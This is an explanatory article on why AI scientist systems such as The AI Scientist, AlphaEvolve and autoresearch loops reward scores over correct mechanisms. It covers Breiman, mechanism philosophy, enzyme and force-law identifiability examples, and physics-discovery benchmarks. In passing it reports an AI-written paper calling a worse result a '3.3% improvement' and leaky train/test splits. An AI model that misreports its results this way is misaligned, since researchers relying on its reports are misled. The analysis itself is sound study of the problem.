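# Why AI scientist systems tend to optimise for empirical performance rather than mechanistic validity

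## AI scientist systems and where a score enters their work

An AI scientist system is software that uses a language model to carry out several stages of research, from hypothesis to experiment to written report, with little human help. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and one that does this well enough can also write working code and passable scientific prose. It can't run anything on its own, so it needs a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, roles and a work loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, executes the program that comes back, returns the result or error message, and prompts it for the next step.

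The term "AI scientist" covers a wide range of systems. *A SURVEY OF AI SCIENTISTS* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) sorts more than fifty of them by six stages of research, from literature review to the finished paper, and finds that most handle two or three stages well and barely address the rest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the term more strictly than most of the literature. It reserves the name for systems that complete the whole research loop, including revising the hypothesis, and classes several of the best-known examples as "agentic" software.

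All these systems need a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. A scorer does this by turning each output into a number or a pass/fail verdict. The scorer may be a test set, a program, a panel of people, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's output.

Computers did scientific work long before language models existed. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed in the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, the weights of the fragments into which a molecule breaks. King recounts that it combined a heuristic search through possible structures with chemical knowledge that the team had written down explicitly. A chemist who doubted an answer could go back through the rules that had produced it. A language model has no such list of rules, but people can inspect its trace, the full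 record of a system's steps, code, tool calls and intermediate results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) treats such a record as the main object of study: code edits, launched runs, measurements, crashes and follow-up proposals. A trace shows what the system did but, unlike DENDRAL's rules, may not show why the model proposed one change and not another.

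### One run of The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators, is the best-documented system of this kind. It does research on machine learning, so every experiment is a computer program. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a branching search. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, covers both designs and includes many of the prompts.

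In the 2024 version, a human supplies a template, a small program that already trains a standard model. A language model, instructed to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student", proposes variations on the template. It writes an experimental plan for each idea and rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It then searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and decides whether the idea is novel. Lu and colleagues describe one run in detail, in which the idea was to improve a diffusion model (a network that generates data by removing noise step by step) by splitting it into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail. The language model rated this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and Lu and colleagues note that such self-assessments tend to be high.

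The later versions need no template. The model writes something closer to a grant proposal, with a hypothesis, planned experiments and likely risks, and revises it after reading the literature. The required format no longer includes numerical marks. People did some of the choosing instead, at least for the three manuscripts that the team sent to a workshop. They picked three ideas out of roughly forty, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review.

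**Code and experiment.** In the 2024 system, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, retrying each failed one up to four times. Ordinary code inside the template scores the results. For the diffusion template, this code reports training time, generation time, a loss, and an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points is from that of the real ones (lower is better). The prompt also lists the unmodified program's results, which gives Aider a baseline to beat. On a dataset of points in the shape of a dinosaur, the two-branch model reduced the divergence from 0.989 to 0.862, a drop of 12.8%. On another, of two interlocking crescents, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.090 to 0.093.

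Machine learning researchers normally compute such numbers on held-out data, which they keep back from fitting and use only to test predictions. The diffusion template instead computes the loss and the divergence on the same 100,000 points that the network trained on. This probably matters little with that many points in two dimensions, but a similar lapse in the 2025 version could have mattered more. Yamada and colleagues inspected the code behind their most successful manuscript and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.

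**Choice of the next branch.** The 2024 version has no branches. The model reads the last result, revises its plan and goes on. From 2025 the system grows a tree, in which each node is one version of the experiment with its code, metrics and plots, and each child node is a repair or a refinement of its parent. Several scorers act on a node in turn:

- The Python interpreter comes first. Code that crashes makes the node "buggy".
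- A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then looks at the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
- Among the nodes that survive, a judge model picks which to develop, going by factors such as "performance metrics, training dynamics, and the quality of generated plots".

AIDE, the earlier program from which the team borrowed the tree, based that choice on a single number, such as validation accuracy. The AI Scientist gives the number to a judge model along with other evidence, which makes the selection more flexible. But none of the three named factors concerns whether the hypothesis correctly explains a result.

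The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, pursuing the main research agenda, and running ablation studies, which remove or alter components to see how much each contributes. After each stage, a judge model selects the best node to start the next. The 2026 paper gives two different rules for leaving the tuning stage. According to its methods section, the stage ends when training curves settle and the code has run on at least two datasets. According to its supplement, the code must outperform a baseline on metrics that the language model itself defined just after generating the idea. The ablation stage is the closest the search comes to testing why something works, but it ends when the computing budget runs out, regardless of what it has found.

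The search prompts instruct the model that criticises each experiment to "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the system later repeats selected experiments with different random seeds and reports means and standard deviations. These repeats show how stable a score is, but they don't change how to interpret it.

In the write-up stage, the 2024 version fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, under instructions to use only real results. The later versions draft the whole paper at once, then revise it. The checks at this stage are mostly about form, such as whether the document compiles, fits the page limit and has figures that agree with their captions. In the diffusion run, the numbers in the main results table matched the experimental logs exactly, but the text still presented the rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

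**Self-review.** Finally, a judge model reviews the manuscript under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and Yamada and colleagues, in 2026, used OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and recommends acceptance or rejection. Another model, acting as conference chair, merges five such reviews. In the 2024 design, the scores can return to the archive of ideas and influence what the system proposes next, although Lu and colleagues left this step out of their experiments to save time. Their automated reviewer agreed with human decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with one another, and human reviewers later scored one of the three workshop manuscripts high enough for acceptance.

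The two-branch diffusion paper scored 5 and was rejected. Lu and colleagues, who have published on diffusion models, accepted that the change improved the generated samples but doubted the paper's explanation. The branch for local detail was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but a coding error passed on only two of the four enlarged dimensions, so the input was in effect not enlarged. They guessed that the network had come to resemble a mixture of experts, a design that uses learned weights to combine the outputs of several subnetworks. They added that this might still produce the split between global and local features that the paper described, but that the claim needed more rigorous investigation. The automated reviewer had requested more detail about the enlarging step but had not identified the fault.

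### Other designs

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, works without a paper or a reviewer. It keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. Only correct programs with high ranks go back into the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), though the ranking also keeps some variety in features such as program length so that the population does not converge on one solution. Much of the scientific judgement therefore goes into defining the task and its evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering which constraints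 and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

The "autoresearch" loop is simpler still. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released it in March 2026, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces the pattern to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one file that the agent may edit. The agent changes the file, trains a small model for a fixed time, such as five minutes, and reads the validation metric. It keeps the change if the metric improved and rolls it back otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to its "scalar and unambiguous" reward. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, the 20 changes cut a larger model's training time by 11%, which is some evidence that their benefit was not specific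 to the small model. Critics told Karpathy that automated tuning of this sort had existed for years, and he answered that the older methods could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model does.

Co-Scientist and Robin produce hypotheses for people to test. In Co-Scientist, a Google system for biomedicine, several agents (language models with different roles) propose and debate hypotheses, then rank and refine the survivors. Robin combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data; it proposes an experiment, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses. Language models again rank the output of language models, but the decisive test is in the laboratory, where some of the proposals have held up. Physical experiments are slow and expensive, so only a few candidates can be tested this way. *AUTORESEARCH AI* (2026), a survey that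 grades systems by autonomy, puts Co-Scientist on the same level as The AI Scientist because humans must still verify the output of both. It describes current systems as strong at search, drafting and coding and much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad directions.

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, works on data that researchers have already collected. A user supplies a dataset and an open-ended objective. For up to twelve hours, the system alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature, using a shared store of findings to coordinate the two. It then writes reports in which each statement cites either code or a paper. In the developers' evaluation, independent scientists scored the reports by judging whether individual statements were accurate.

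The scaffold matters to all of these systems, but its contribution is hard to measure. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that fixed experiment cycles, tree search and specialised roles make agents more reliable but also make it harder to tell how much the underlying model contributes. The models change quickly. The 2025 version of The AI Scientist wrote its code with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 for code, OpenAI's o3 for ideas and criticism of code, GPT-4o for images and for guiding the search, and o4-mini for review. By June 2026, *Project Auto-World* (2026) was running an autoresearch-style loop on Claude Opus 4.6 to find reasoning problems that another network would get wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which users can substitute into The AI Scientist without changing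 the rest of the system. Yamada and colleagues found that newer models produced better papers, as measured by their own automated reviewer.

The concern is that these systems keep results that score well or pass a check, though those results may not rest on a correct account of how the phenomenon arises. Such a result could pass every scorer in the loop and still fail when someone intervenes in the real process or observes it under new conditions.

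## What empirical performance and mechanistic validity mean

Empirical performance is how well an output does on a stated measure. For a model that predicts numbers, the measure is usually the average error on held-out data. For a program from AlphaEvolve, it is whatever the evaluator computes. A performance figure is therefore specific to one measure, one dataset and the conditions under which the data were collected. Mechanistic validity is the degree to which a model's structure matches the real mechanism, so that the model stays right when someone intervenes in the process or the conditions change. King expects an AI scientist to form models that both predict and explain, and notes that a purely predictive model generally works to "an externally specified measure of success".

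### The debate in statistics

Statisticians debated these two aims long before language models existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. In what Breiman calls the data modelling culture, statisticians assume an equation for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression plus random noise, and estimate its coefficients. In the algorithmic modelling culture, they treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and thought this had badly harmed the profession.

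One of Breiman's own projects used mass spectra, the kind of data that DENDRAL interpreted. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to examine every spectrum. Breiman took 30,000 compounds of known structure, set 5,000 aside at random as a test set, and used the rest to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-no questions. The tree was 95% accurate for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Chemical knowledge went into the 1,500 candidate questions, but the tree was judged by its accuracy on the test set and didn't have to explain how molecules break apart.

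Breiman's complaint about data models was partly about mechanism. Interpreting a fitted equation's coefficients yields conclusions about the equation's mechanism, which apply to nature only if the equation is a good model of it. The data modelling culture therefore isn't simply the mechanistic side of the argument, since an assumed regression may have no more to do with the real process than a neural network does. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalls thinking in 2001 that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, although the word "cause" did not appear.

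According to Breiman, the theory behind algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. If so, the average error on a test set estimates the error on further draws from that distribution. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions for "quite different conditions from the data". One of his examples was how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10% would affect US cancer rates. A test set taken from today's records would not test that prediction.

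Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes the distinction more precise. A causal theory relates underlying quantities through some function F. The statistician has only measurements of those quantities, and relates them with a fitted function f. Someone who wants to explain tries to make f match F, while someone who wants to predict can use any f that forecasts new measurements well. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict users' film ratings, shows that information can help with one goal and not the other. One of the winning teams found that knowing which films a user had chosen to rate improved its predictions. Information about actors and directors did not, although the team believed that it explained some of the users' behaviour.

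Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions of every model, not as opposite ends of one scale. Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, scores well on prediction and badly on explanation. Navigators kept using it long after astronomers had disproved it. But researchers usually report explanatory power as a statistic such as R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted model accounts for. R² measures the strength of an association, and the causal interpretation comes from the researcher's theory. Mechanistic validity requires more than a strong association, and philosophers of science have done most of the work of defining it.

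### Mechanisms and interventions

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. A complete description shows how each step leads to the next, so each arrow in a diagram such as A → B → C has to stand for a known activity.

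Machamer and colleagues use early work on how cells build proteins to show that a description can be incomplete, or complete but wrong. In 1953 Paul Zamecnik drew a scheme that correctly included the energy source and the site of assembly but had no step for putting the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 scheme added this step by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. This agreed with the evidence at the time. Biologists then found that the RNA of ribosomes, which hold most of a cell's RNA, varies little between species whose DNA varies a great deal, so it was unlikely to have the right holes for so many different proteins.

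In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls an account like Zamecnik's a sketch and one like Watson's a how-possibly explanation, which is a conjecture about how the phenomenon might arise that may not match how it actually does. The AI Scientist's account of its two-branch diffusion network was also a how-possibly explanation.

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a mapping requirement for mathematical models. Under this requirement, a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to real components or activities of the mechanism and the dependencies between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations.

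Researchers can check such a mapping with interventions. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) defines an intervention on X as a change in X that can affect Y only through X. A causal relationship continues to hold under at least some interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, so the correlation would disappear if someone set the barometer with a random number generator.

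A mechanism also has parts, and Woodward requires that each part can in principle be changed without changing the rules that govern the others. For example, greasing a slope changes the friction on a block sliding down it but not the pull of gravity. An acceptable model of a mechanism must therefore let its user work out how the overall result would change if any one component changed, even if nobody could make that change in practice.

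These accounts can be combined. A model is mechanistically valid, over some range of conditions, to the degree that its parts and dependencies correspond to real ones. The evidence for this is that changing a part in the model has the same result as changing its counterpart in the world. This evidence is a kind of predictive success, but it differs from ordinary test-set accuracy because the investigator chooses conditions under which a model with the wrong structure should fail.

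In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test for AI systems. They take a mechanism from a published paper, write it as equations with numerical values, and use it to generate responses for the conditions recorded in a real dataset. An agent sees some of these data and writes a hypothesis in its own words. A separate language model, which sees the hypothesis but not the data, judges whether the hypothesis implies that the response will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes and the rest stay fixed. The score is the share of these judgements that agree with the true mechanism.

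### A straight line fitted to an enzyme

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction by binding a molecule, its substrate, and converting it into a product. Suppose that the true reaction rate v depends on the substrate concentration S (in arbitrary units) as

v = 10S / (100 + S).

The formula reflects a limited supply of enzyme. At low concentrations most enzyme molecules are unbound, so doubling S almost doubles the rate. At high concentrations nearly all are bound to substrate, and the rate levels off towards 10. The number 100 is the concentration at which the rate reaches half its maximum.

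Now suppose someone measures the rate only at S = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best-fitting straight line through the origin is v = 0.0961S.

| S | True rate | Straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0990 | 0.0961 | −2.9% |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.192 | −2.0% |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.288 | −1.0% |
| 4 | 0.385 | 0.384 | −0.1% |
| 5 | 0.476 | 0.481 | +0.9% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 9.61 | +92% |
| 1000 | 9.09 | 96.1 | +957% |

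Held-out points from the same range would not expose the problem. The ratio of the line's predicted rate to the true rate is 0.961 + 0.00961S, which rises only from 0.971 at S = 1 to 1.009 at S = 5. At S = 2.5, for example, the line gives 0.240 and the true formula gives 0.244. The predicted rate reaches twice the true rate at about S = 108, but measurements below S = 5 would not reveal that error, however many were taken.

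A careful person with very precise data might notice that the line is too low at one end and too high at the other. Measurement noise of a few per cent would hide this pattern, and a scorer that returned only the average error, about 1.4%, would leave it out even if there were no noise.

The line also fails when someone changes the enzyme instead of the substrate. Doubling the enzyme raises only the maximum rate, from 10 to 20. Adding a competitive inhibitor, a molecule that occupies the binding site without reacting, raises only the 100. The true formula has a separate number for each change, as Woodward's condition requires, but the line combines the two into one, so its user can't work out what either change would do.

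### Four things that mechanistic validity is not

**Interpretability** is how easily a person can understand a model. The straight line is easier to understand than the true formula, but it is wrong. In Breiman's more realistic example, a statistician wants the best regression that uses five of thirty variables. Of the roughly 140,000 candidates, many typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman prints three such equations. Each is easy to read, but no variable appears in all three, so a reader would draw different conclusions from each about which variables matter.

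People also tend to draw causal conclusions from readable models. Breiman showed Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal trials. One branch separated the slower District N from the other districts, and afterwards one judge told another that "those guys in District N" had been dragging their feet. The tree showed that cases there took longer, but a heavier caseload could also have explained the delay.

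**An estimated causal effect** can be right while the mechanism remains unknown. Within its range, the enzyme line passes Woodward's minimal test, because raising S from 2 to 4 by hand nearly doubles the rate. In a well-studied example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose when lactose is present, and an experimenter can establish this by adding and removing the sugar. The result fits at least two mechanisms: lactose might switch the enzyme genes on directly, or it might disable a repressor, a protein that keeps them off.

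As Woodward recounts, biologists could tell these two models apart by changing a different part, the gene for the repressor. Cells with a broken copy make the enzymes whether or not lactose is around, which the repressor model predicts and the direct-switch model does not.

**Reproducibility** means that repeating the work gives the same result. If a hundred laboratories measured the enzyme between S = 1 and S = 5, all of them would get a slope near 0.096. A reproducible score doesn't guarantee that the models behind it have the same structure. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and grew a decision tree again, the new tree could look quite different and have almost the same test error.

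**Honesty** concerns whether a report truthfully describes what its author did and found, which is separate from mechanistic validity. The two-branch diffusion paper called a worse result an "improvement". Correcting that sentence would have been easy, but it would not have resolved the doubt about why the network worked. Someone could also invent data to support a mechanism that happens to be real.

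### Hard cases

Every useful model leaves something out, so a definition of mechanistic validity that required a perfect match would rule out most of science. In the textbook law of friction, the friction on a sliding block is proportional to the force pressing it against the surface. Woodward points out that the constant in this law sums up many contact forces that physicists still do not fully understand, and that the law fails if the pressing force becomes very large. He still counts the law as causal because it holds under some interventions on that force.

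By that standard, one form of the enzyme line is also valid. When S is far below 100, the true formula reduces to roughly v = 0.1S, where 0.1 is the maximum rate divided by the half-saturation concentration. A biochemist who derives this line knows what the slope represents and where the approximation stops working. The fitted line, v = 0.0961S, is nearly the same equation, but fitting it provides neither piece of knowledge. Validity therefore depends on what an equation's symbols represent and the range over which someone claims it holds, as well as on the equation itself.

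A correct mechanism can also predict badly because its parameters are wrong. Suppose a scientist has the right formula for the enzyme but puts the half-saturation concentration at 50 when it is really 100. Between S = 1 and S = 5 the predicted rates are 91–98% too high, and any accuracy score computed in that range would favour the straight line. At S = 1000 the same formula gives 9.5, within 5% of the truth. The formula therefore meets the half of the definition about matching structure but not the half about staying right. It is sensible to call its structure valid and its parameters invalid. The formula already gives the right kind of behaviour, including the levelling off, and better measurements could correct the parameters, whereas no choice of slope would make the straight line level off.

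A false model may predict better than the true one even when nobody has made a mistake. Shmueli divides the expected squared error of a prediction into random noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using the wrong form of model, and the variance from estimating parameters from a limited sample. A simpler, false model has more bias but can have less variance because it has fewer parameters to estimate. In a linear regression, leaving out one genuine term improves predictions on average if the noise variance exceeds the sum of the squared systematic errors that the omission causes at the measured points.

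For the enzyme line, that sum over the five concentrations is about 0.00005. With one measurement at each concentration, noise with a standard deviation above roughly 0.007, only about 2.5% of the rate at S = 3, would be enough to favour the line. This calculation is approximate because the true formula is not a linear regression. Shmueli lists noisy data, small samples, highly correlated predictors, and omitted factors that are weak or vary little as conditions that favour the false model.

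Xie and colleagues ran their test on written descriptions of the true mechanisms, and the results show how much the numbers matter when the structure is right. With equations and parameter values included, the descriptions gave the right direction of change in 96.8% of comparisons on easy tasks and 97.5% on hard ones. Without them, the figures fell to 87.6% and 82.9%, presumably because the outcome depends on the numbers when two processes push in opposite directions. The best agent reached 64.9% and 50.8%. Missing numbers could explain only part of that shortfall, so the agents were also getting structure wrong or leaving it out.

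Finally, a model may be valid at only one level of description. The enzyme formula takes binding as given and does not explain why half-saturation comes at 100. That depends on the shape and charge of the binding site, so predicting the effect of a mutation there would require a more detailed model. Machamer and colleagues regard this as normal, because mechanisms nest inside one another and researchers in each field stop at the parts they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely use quantum mechanics to discuss a chemical bond. Being valid at only one level is therefore not a defect, but it doesn't support claims about the levels below.

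Some models in psychology do not describe physical parts. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that certain models of object recognition and categorisation are not mechanistic but still meet the standards for a good explanation. Woodward is more sceptical about the box-and-arrow diagrams common in the field, since psychologists rarely have convincing evidence that they could change what one box stands for without disturbing the rest. If Weiskopf is right, a model can explain something without being mechanistically valid, but showing that it does would take evidence beyond a low prediction error.

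## Why a good fit can leave the mechanism undetermined

One measurement at a high substrate concentration would have shown that the straight line fitted to the enzyme data was wrong. A harder problem arises when two models with different mechanisms predict the same result for every measurement the investigator can make. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. Sometimes more precise data or a wider range of conditions would distinguish the models. But if their predictions are identical for every experiment of a certain kind, no amount of further data of that kind will separate them.

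Whether a good fit can determine the mechanism is, mathematically, a question of identifiability. A system is identifiable if the available observations could, in principle, determine its true dynamics uniquely (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025, *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*). Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström defined a version of identifiability as early as 1970 that assumes perfect, noise-free data.

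### A force law with two unknowns

Suppose that two charged particles repel each other with a force

F = kq/r²,

where r is the distance between them, k is a constant of nature and q is the product of the two charges. An experimenter can set r and measure F exactly, but knows neither k nor either charge. If k = 2 and q = 3, the force is 6/r². If k = 1 and q = 6, it is also 6/r². The two models agree at every distance, so a held-out test at new distances can't tell them apart, even far outside the range of the original data. They still make different claims about the world. Between two particles of charge 1 at r = 1, the first predicts a force of 2 and the second a force of 1.

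The sensitivity matrix S shows the problem without anyone having to guess the rival model. It has a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the derivative of the predicted measurement with respect to that parameter. At k = 2 and q = 3 it looks like this:

| Measurement | ∂F/∂k = q/r² | ∂F/∂q = k/r² |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 3 | 2 |
| r = 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| r = 3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

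The first column is 1.5 times the second in every row, so the matrix's rank, the number of its independent columns, is 1. The data therefore determine only one combination of the two parameters.

We can find what the data leave undetermined by looking for a small change (a, b) in (k, q) that doesn't alter any prediction. Every row gives the same condition, 3a + 2b = 0, so the change must be a multiple of (2, −3), the null direction. Adding one hundredth of this vector to (2, 3) gives k = 2.02 and q = 2.97, whose product is 5.9994 instead of 6. The product changes slightly because the null direction is a straight line tangent to the curve kq = 6, and the force is exactly constant only along the curve. At k = 1 and q = 6, the null direction is (1, −6).

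Suppose the experimenter adds a pair of particles whose charges are both known to be 1. The force between them is k/r², so a measurement at r = 1 adds the row (1, 0) to the matrix. This row is not a multiple of (3, 2), so the rank rises to 2. If the measured force is 2, then k = 2, and q = 3 follows from the first pair.

Measuring a second pair of *unknown* charges would not have determined k, because the product of those charges is also unknown. Doubling k and halving both products would leave every force the same, so the experimenter would learn only the ratio of the two products. Measuring a known pair gives k, and therefore the first pair's product q, but not its individual charges. Charges of 1 and 3 remain indistinguishable from charges of 1.5 and 2 until the experimenter pairs one of the unknown charges with a known one.

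Rank is all-or-nothing, so a sensitivity matrix can have full rank and still leave parameters poorly determined when the data are noisy. The enzyme formula v = VS/(K + S) is an example. Here V is the maximum rate, K is the half-saturation concentration and S is the substrate concentration. At concentrations from 1 to 5, the rate depends almost entirely on the ratio V/K, so the two columns of the sensitivity matrix are nearly proportional. Suppose the rate is measured once at each of the five concentrations, with noise of standard deviation 0.007, about the level at which the straight line began to predict better than the true formula. To a linear approximation, a fit then gives the slope V/K to within about 4%, but the standard errors of V and K are each about as large as the parameter itself, so the data barely constrain how the rate levels off.

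### Three reasons for a plateau

An AI scientist system that has stopped improving may need a better idea, or it may be looking for something that its data don't contain. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built an agent that tries to find out which. A language model proposes hypotheses and experiments. Ordinary numerical code then computes the sensitivity matrix for the current model on the current data and returns one of three verdicts:

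- **Capability limit.** The matrix has full rank, so the data can fix the parameters. The agent has not found the law and should keep searching.
- **Resolvable within the class.** The data leave some combination of parameters open, but another experiment of the kind that the agent can already run would help to fix it.
- **Certified exhausted.** No experiment of that kind can fix the combination. The agent should change the kind of experiment or report only what the data do determine.

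A failed search for a better experiment is not enough to establish the third verdict. If the model has an explicit formula, the code keeps the distance, time or dose as a symbol, differentiates the prediction along the null direction and checks that the derivative is zero for every value of that symbol. If the model is a black box, the code can only sample many experiments, which gives evidence but not proof.

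Their clearest example comes from pharmacology. After a patient swallows a drug, its concentration in the blood depends on how fast the body absorbs and eliminates it, on the fraction F that reaches the bloodstream, and on the volume V through which it spreads. F and V enter the formula only as the ratio F/V. With 24 blood samples over 24 hours, the matrix had rank 3 for four parameters. Sampling four times as often, or for 72 hours, did not change the rank. Adding an intravenous dose, for which F is 1 by definition, raised it to 4. This dose serves the same purpose as the known pair of charges, and pharmacologists already use this design to separate F from V.

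Shetty and Braga-Neto point out that if a set of parameter values gives identical predictions for every experiment in some class, any score that depends on the parameters only through those predictions is the same across the set. An agent therefore gets the same score on held-out experiments from that class whether it finds the true values or others in the set. This applies to the usual practice of setting aside some of the data at random.

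The method has two mathematical limits. First, a zero derivative doesn't always mean that a parameter has no effect. In the model f = b³x², the derivative with respect to b is 3b²x², which is zero at b = 0 for every x, even though b = 0 and b = 1 give different predictions. The code guards against this by checking whether the rank rises at nearby parameter values. Second, the method examines only the neighbourhood of one solution. In the drug model, swapping the absorption and elimination rates and rescaling F/V to match gives exactly the same blood concentrations after an oral dose, but the local check does not detect this second solution.

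Shetty and Braga-Neto tested the whole agent on an invented physics called the Alien Universe. Two bodies attract each other by an inverse-square force with a short-range correction. Each body also has a hidden charge, and the product of the two charges adds a repulsion and changes how the bodies respond to sideways motion. In one condition the agent sees only one pair, so the product is a constant and the data give no evidence that it comes from a property of each body. In the other condition it sees several pairs with different charges. Each run is scored by how far it gets through four steps: finding the inverse-square force, the correction, the existence of a hidden property, and how the force depends on that property. The agent reached at least the third step in 8 of 8 runs with several pairs and in 1 of 8 with a single pair.

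That contrast overstates what the extra data did, as Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge:

- The instructions for the several-pairs condition told the agent that the systems differed in one unobserved property of each body and gave it symbols for that property. This is most of what the third step asks.
- The single-pair runs could not pass the main test for the third step by construction. A looser test credited the one that got there.
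- The several-pairs runs also had a tool for fitting exponents and feedback on the remaining errors, which the single-pair runs lacked.
- Runs shared a memory of judging criteria, so they were not independent.

A follow-up experiment tested the data and the tools separately. With several pairs but no tools, all eight runs earned credit for the hidden property, but only two had also found the correction and so reached the third step in order. With the tools but only a single pair, one run reached that step. Shetty and Braga-Neto treat the test as a check that their switch between the two conditions works, not as evidence of unprompted discovery. The algebra gives a stronger reason to take identifiability seriously than these sixteen runs do.

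Knowing which parameter direction the data leave undetermined doesn't guarantee a sensible next experiment. In a small demonstration, a language model learned which direction this was and chose between two experiments. In three of five scored calls, it chose to test systems with different charges, which would help. In the other two, it chose a new starting position, which could not.

### Accurate trajectories, failed explanations

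*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out the laws of 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In some, forces fade unusually fast with distance or reverse over time, and others contain invisible particles. An agent places test particles and sees noisy data on how they move, for up to sixteen rounds. It then submits a program that predicts motion and a short explanation in words. The program's score is its error on held-out trajectories, and a judge model scores the explanation against a rubric that people wrote for that world. To pass, an agent needs a normalised error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

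Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eleven models, passed 26% of worlds with one attempt and half with five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest trajectory error, 0.002 against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanation score was slightly lower, 0.59 against 0.61, but that difference is within the margin of error. When GPT-5.5 had more than four rounds of experiments, its trajectory error continued to fall, but its explanations did not significantly improve. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its parameters.

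Some of the failed explanations lost marks even though they gave the correct law. In the world called "fractional", the simulator derives the force from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the operator in the usual equation for a gravitational field. An agent running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B submitted an inverse-square law with a mean squared error of only 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it had missed the fractional operator and the "slower decay" of the force. Shetty and Braga-Neto later showed that the force in this world is exactly 1/r². It also decays faster, not slower, than the 1/r force that the ordinary operator gives in two dimensions.

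Shetty and Braga-Neto found the same flaw in a second world, "circle", which uses the same operator with a different setting. In both worlds, full marks require the agent to name a fractional operator instead of a power law, although the two give identical forces in every experiment the agent may run. They then took the public results for thirteen models and selected the combinations of model and world in which the predicted trajectories were accurate on average. All 15 such combinations in these two worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in the worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could determine everything the rubric grades. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time if the combinations were independent.

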